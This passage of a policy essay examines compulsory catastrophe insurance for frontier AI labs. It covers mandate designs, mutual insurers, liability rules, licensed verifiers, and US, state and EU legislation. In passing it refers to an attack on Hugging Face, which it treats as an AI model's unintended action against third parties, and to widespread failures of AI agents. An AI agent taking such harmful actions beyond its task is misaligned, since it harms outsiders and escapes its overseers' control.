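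The AI insurance business already has close ties to the labs. VentureBeat reports that Kvist joined Anthropic in early 2022 as its first product and sales hire, and that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann invested in AIUC. Another AIUC founder, Rajiv Dattani, used to be METR's chief operating officer. Kvist also said that large insurers' balance sheets would back AIUC's policies. AIUC may therefore bear little of the loss if the tests it runs miss something, which weakens Kvist's argument about the incentive to tell the truth.

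None of this shows that AIUC has been lenient, and its certificate is not meant for frontier labs. But if it began inspecting Anthropic, the investment would be a direct conflict of interest. Conflicts from past jobs are harder to avoid, because a ban on everyone who had worked at a lab would leave few qualified inspectors. Insurers could instead keep inspectors away from labs in which they or their investors hold shares, and publish any other ties.

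## What laws would make labs buy cover and admit inspectors?

A lab that voluntarily bought $2 billion of catastrophe cover would pay premiums and admit inspectors while its rivals did neither. Trout therefore doubts that the market will produce this kind of insurance without a law. If customers or investors asked for proof of cover, the largest developers could supply it through captives, which are insurers they own, without changing their practices.

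Insurers also have reasons not to sell this cover. They usually enter a new market by selling small policies and adjusting the price as claims come in. That works for faulty chatbots, but insurers can't wait for several AI catastrophes before setting a price. Trout expects them to exclude such losses, and many are already preparing to exclude AI altogether. Allen, writing for the think tank CSIS, cites an April 2026 report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. More than 60 insurers have filed such requests this year.

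The market may well provide cover for retailers and their chatbots without new laws. Allen reports that Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a separate market will grow as it did for cyber losses. But the specialist AI policies sold so far stop at $25 million to $50 million, so they are little evidence of whether anyone would volunteer to insure a frontier lab against a catastrophe.

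### A weak mandate and a strong one

Trout compares two laws that would make insurance compulsory.

| | Weak mandate | Strong mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers, and businesses that use their models | Only the few developers at the frontier |
| Losses covered | A wide range, many of them small and frequent | Named catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
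| Exclusions | Allowed | None for biological and similar weapons, failures of critical infrastructure, or widespread failures of AI agents |
| Who may provide the cover | Almost any insurer, including a captive | Insurers with a high rating for financial strength, and no captives |

Under the weak mandate, businesses would have little trouble finding cover. Insurers that specialize in unusual risks would compete for them, at first charging extra for the uncertainty and then cutting prices to win customers and collect data on claims. Many would exclude AI risks from their ordinary policies and cover them separately, so customers would at least know what they had bought. But these insurers would divide their attention among many customers, and Trout expects them to do little to make any customer safer.

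The richest labs would use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. An ordinary insurer worries about its financial rating because customers check it, but a captive has no outside customers. If the parent company wanted to take more risk, its captive would probably agree and accept a lower rating.

Insurers would also exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them. Even if the law forbade this, the low limit would give them little reason to study the danger. If the yearly chance of disaster is 1%, the expected claims on a $100 million policy are $1 million a year, a tenth of the $10 million that inspecting one lab cost in the earlier example. With a $2 billion limit, the expected claims are $20 million a year, so an inspection that halved the risk would save the insurer the $10 million it cost.

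A broad mandate would also be hard on small firms. Trout says that technology companies typically pay between 0.3% and 3% of the policy limit each year for errors and omissions cover. At those rates, $100 million of cover would cost $300,000 to $3 million a year, which a technology giant could easily afford but which might bankrupt a start-up with ten employees. The strong mandate avoids this problem by applying only to frontier developers. If lawmakers later extended it to smaller developers, Trout suggests, the required cover could increase with their level of activity.

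The ban on captives is harder to justify to a company that could pay a $20 billion bill from its own cash. If the mandate were meant only to ensure that victims got paid, a rich lab with a captive would satisfy it. Trout wants the ban because insurance is also supposed to correct labs' overconfidence and counter the pressure on them to race each other, and a subsidiary that takes orders from the lab can't do either. Anyone who doubts that an outside insurer would do this has little reason to support the ban.

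### Who would sell $2 billion of cover?

Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer cover for these catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Cyber insurance usually costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. Trout expects that labs would find no sellers for cover much above $500 million. Some companies hold far more insurance than that, but against risks such as fires and industrial accidents, for which insurers have long records.

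The mandate alone would stop frontier AI development, because it would require labs to buy a policy that nobody sold. Trout calls that outcome "a pyrrhic victory", though some people might welcome it. The government would have to arrange a supply of cover before the mandate took effect.

Trout's first choice is a mutual insurer owned by the labs. Premiums should be lower, because any surplus would go back to the labs. Labs could also ease the shortage of inspectors by lending the mutual engineers, as power companies do in the nuclear industry. The government might need to do little more than signal that it would not challenge the arrangement. According to Trout, the McCarran-Ferguson Act already shields insurers from much of federal competition law, although a mutual still couldn't exclude a lab arbitrarily.

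Afroze, of the Center for AI & Digital Policy and Widener University's law school in Delaware, proposes insuring businesses that use AI agents on the model of protection and indemnity clubs, through which shipowners have insured each other since 1855. Those clubs had many members, though, and a mutual of five labs would struggle to build up enough money. If each lab paid 8% a year for $2 billion of cover, or $160 million, the mutual would collect $800 million a year. A single full claim would use up two and a half years of premiums. If it came at the end of the first year, the mutual would be $1.2 billion short, and the five labs would have to add $240 million each. They could afford to, but the mutual's rules would have to give it the right to demand the money, as the rules for the second layer of nuclear operators' cover do.

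If the labs could not agree to form a mutual, the government could set up a joint underwriting association and make insurers share the risk through it. Trout thinks the threat of this might be enough to get the labs to form a mutual, since the association would charge more and probably do less to prevent losses. But the labs wouldn't own the association, so they couldn't agree among themselves on a lenient standard, an advantage Trout doesn't stress.

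States normally create these associations to guarantee that people can get cover, which could weaken this one as an overseer. If it had to accept every lab, it could raise the price or set conditions, but it would lack Hartford's strongest power, which was to turn dangerous customers away. The law would have to let it refuse a lab that failed a safety requirement. Either kind of insurer would also be the only seller of cover that labs needed to operate, so refusing a lab would amount to closing it. The established labs that owned the mutual might write standards that only they could meet, so a new lab would need a right of appeal to a regulator or a court.

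### What the policy would insure against

The policy would pay only for harm for which the lab was legally liable. Trout wants strict liability for the named catastrophes, perhaps assigned to the developer alone, as nuclear law assigns it to the reactor operator. But if only the developer were liable, businesses using its model would have less reason to be careful, because the developer would pay for the damage they caused.

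Trout points to laws from the 1910s that made American employers responsible for injuries at work. Insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. But factories also changed greatly over those two decades, and the figure doesn't separate the effect of the insurers' work from that of better machinery. Factory injuries were also common enough for insurers to learn from.

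Legislators have been wary of this approach. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have more clearly made developers liable for certain catastrophes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later bills in California, New York and Michigan focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for certain uses, but possibly lighter rules for technologies that have proved safer, as self-driving cars may.

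Liability has since returned to the agenda in Washington. In October Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for outsiders harmed by AI to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The bill would give labs more reason to buy insurance without requiring it.

Compulsory insurance could create a lobby against liability, because an insurer with guaranteed customers does better if courts make those customers pay less often. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people push the other way, that courts in many places award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of changes to American injury law in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. None of this evidence comes from an insurer owned by its customers. A mutual owned by the labs would share their interest in weaker liability, though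 the labs would presumably lobby for that anyway.

Some harms would remain outside any such system. Trout gives the example of the slow closure of American newsrooms, which has so many causes that no court could say who owed what to whom.

### Labs abroad and models that anyone can copy

A lab might move to another country to avoid the mandate. Shipping offers a possible answer, since nearly all major oil ports refuse tankers without liability insurance, wherever their owners are based. Allen recalls that Iran's exports fell sharply when the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil in 2012. A mandate could likewise apply to any frontier developer that sold its models or rented computing power in the United States, and most labs would find it expensive to give up the American market.

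It would not reach a developer that stayed out of that market. Other governments may have different plans for insurance. In March China named AI as a priority for specialized insurance and public risk reserves. Allen says the aim is to speed up the use of AI, and the insurers involved have little reason to slow a lab down.

Models with published weights are a harder problem. An insurer could inspect such a model before its release, but once people had copied the weights, raising the price, adding a safeguard or cancelling the policy would not affect those copies. The harm might also come long after a yearly policy expired, so the law could require the developer to buy several years of cover before publishing a frontier model. For a university or a small group with few assets, that would probably amount to a ban on publishing. If the developer had closed down or was beyond the reach of American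 courts, there would be nobody to insure.

### Data, exclusions and a backstop

Allen's CSIS paper, published in September, proposes four measures that stop well short of a mandate. They are mostly meant to repair the market for ordinary AI insurance. Their order matters because Allen thinks the later ones depend on the data that the first would collect.

That first recommendation is a database of AI incidents at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For routine failures, Allen wants to copy the aviation reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers file tens of thousands of reports a year because the system removes their names and gives them some protection from punishment. For severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, reporting would be compulsory, and the law would keep the reports out of lawsuits.

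This could work well for hospitals and banks, but anonymity would not protect a frontier lab. There are so few frontier labs that readers could often guess which one a report described, and they would have recognized OpenAI in a report of the Hugging Face attack. Allen also argues that AI incidents are safer to share than software flaws, since attackers learn nothing useful from a medical code that a model made up. But a report explaining how someone got past a model's safeguards against helping with weapons could be useful to the next attacker.

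Allen's second proposal needs no new law. State insurance regulators would meet, with federal advice, to agree on how broad AI exclusions should be. They would also identify which losses businesses can no longer insure, and set a deadline for insurers to say whether each type of policy covers AI. Starting in 2019, Lloyd's made its members say whether their policies covered cyber losses. Otherwise, customers may not find out what their policies cover until they are in court. In February a Delaware judge ruled that more than twenty of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction.

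The third is a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that hit many policyholders at once. Congress would prepare it now and activate it only if the market needed it. Allen prefers layers like those in nuclear insurance to a plain subsidy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* sketches two layers, which Allen borrows: about $500 million of private cover, then an industry fund in the low tens of billions. Allen would add federal money for losses that exceed both.

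Congress would also have to define an AI catastrophe in advance. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, GovAI's July insurance blueprint, asks more of insurers themselves. It describes eight things they would need, including incident data, catastrophe models, safety standards and continuous monitoring. It argues that with all eight, and cooperation across the industry, AI policies could have limits in the billions by 2030. For the worst risks, it suggests some combination of a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops. Trout and Koyejo wrote it with 35 others, including Gabriel Weil and two founders of AIUC, so its support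 for a mutual does not independently confirm Trout's own articles. Schwarcz and Wolff's support for common incident reporting counts for more, since they are sceptics.

### Licensed verifiers

Allen's last recommendation is to license independent verification organizations, private bodies that would check AI systems against measurable standards. Fathom, the non-profit that devised the idea, paid for Allen's paper, so the recommendation is unsurprising, but several legislatures have also taken up the idea.

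Connecticut passed a law in June that lets the state license up to five verifiers in a trial starting in July 2027. The state decides which harms to prevent, and the verifiers work out the technical tests. Companies take part voluntarily, and if someone later sues them, a court must give the verification a certain weight as evidence. Bills in California and Ohio would give companies more legal protection. California's SB 813 would limit liability for systems that a licensed body has certified. Under Ohio's HB 628, courts would presume that a verified company was not liable for the kind of harm the verifier had checked. A victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company had deliberately done wrong, misled the verifier, or hidden a serious risk that it found later.

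The Ohio rule would undermine insurance as a source of oversight. An insurer that faces a 1% yearly chance of paying $2 billion has an expected cost of $20 million a year. If four out of five claims failed because of verification, that cost would fall to $4 million, even though the model would be just as dangerous. A $10 million safeguard that removed the risk would no longer be worth buying. Strict liability would have the opposite effect.

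Weil objects, as Allen reports, that labs would choose and pay their own verifiers, and would shop for a lenient one as bond issuers did with rating agencies. Allen replies that verifiers would need a public licence, that the state bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check, and that an insurer relying on the verification would still have its own money at stake. A licence that a state can withdraw is a real improvement on the rating-agency system. But labs would still pay the verifiers, even with the ban on shareholdings, and the insurer would have much less money at stake wherever verification protected the lab from lawsuits.

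The first federal version, the Great American AI Act, was stricter about access. The draft, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have required large frontier developers to hire a licensed verifier within a year and again every six months. Developers would have had to show the verifier unredacted documents, with protection for trade secrets, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, more than twice the $160 million premium in the earlier example. An insurance mandate could include the same right of access, so that insurers wouldn't have to bargain for it.

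### What labs must already do

California's AI transparency law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Trout says it also protects whistleblowers, and considers it a step in the right direction because it makes damaging facts harder to hide. The law does not require labs to buy insurance or use outside auditors.

New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law signed in July go further. Allen reports that both require frontier developers to obtain third-party audits, and that Illinois requires reports of critical incidents within 72 hours. But neither state licenses the auditors, sets standards for their independence or attaches legal consequences to their findings, so a lab could comply by choosing a friendly auditor and filing the report. Allen examines how these laws affect insurance and mentions no duty to insure in either.

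These laws cover a narrower range of harms than an insurer might want. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. A flaw that killed one person in each of a hundred separate incidents might not count.

The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. It makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defects even if they were not careless. Victims still have to show that the product was defective, which could be difficult with an AI model. Allen overlooks this directive in concluding that national courts and contracts between companies now decide who pays for most AI harm, after the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive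 in 2025. The EU's AI Act separately provides for public inspection by letting the Commission evaluate the most capable general-purpose models and demand access to them. European law does not, however, require frontier labs to insure.

### Bills before Congress

On September 29, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a safety accord. In December, the two sides set a December 31 deadline for each company to hire an outside safety auditor. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and has no penalties for missing the deadline. The accord could still help insurers, who could ask to see the auditors' reports before selling a policy.

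The table compares the accord with the main proposals for a federal law. Its entries on the three bills come from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and its entries on the draft that Anthropic has circulated come from *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

| Proposal | Who would inspect | What the government could do |
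|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the labs | Set safety standards and block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Refuse to approve a model's release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | Block a dangerous model, but without binding federal safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom labs may pay | Block a model only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
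| White House accord | Auditors whom the labs hire | Nothing, if a lab ignores the accord |

All five therefore bring in outsiders, but Hashim and colleagues describe no requirement to buy insurance in any of the three bills, and neither the accord nor Anthropic's draft appears to include one. Congress is considering both inspection and liability, but without the insurer that Trout would use to connect them.

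The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving insurers something to cover, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This seems to include an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It might not include an attack by a terrorist who followed a model's instructions, since the terrorist would be the one acting. In that case, an insurer would have good reason to check how a lab isolates its agents but much less reason to check what its models know about viruses. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and only one Republican supports it so far.

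Under Anthropic's draft, a lab could not make an evaluator's pay depend on the results, and the evaluator would have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Those rules are sensible for any inspector, including an insurer's. But a lab that disliked an honest evaluator could still hire a different one next time. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

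States may be able to act on insurance first, since they already regulate insurers. Earlier federal drafts could have limited their power to do so. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the June draft could override three state laws on frontier developers, and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged that the draft's effect on state law would make the whole bill do more harm than good. The three bills now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in force. A state such as California could therefore try requiring labs that do business there to buy cover, although arranging $2 billion of cover per lab would be harder for one state than for Congress.

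Perhaps Congress should instead skip insurers and pay for its own inspectors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a framework that relied on private assessors, pointed out that with only about five frontier labs, government assessors might be both faster and more independent. If a private system seems to be working, politicians may also see less need to build public expertise, and the government could then be unable to tell whether the private inspectors were any good. Trout accepts that this is a serious worry but replies that private regulation can work better when the government might step in, and that private regulators and the government can share incident data.

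The order in which lawmakers set up government evaluation and insurance probably matters. Nuclear insurers can draw on the NRC's findings, whereas relying on cyber insurers for data contributed to a ten-year delay in compulsory reporting. If government evaluators were already working inside the labs, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, an insurer could start from their findings and add its own money and conditions. If insurance came first, the insurer would have to build that knowledge itself, and Congress might see the insurance as a reason to delay government evaluation.
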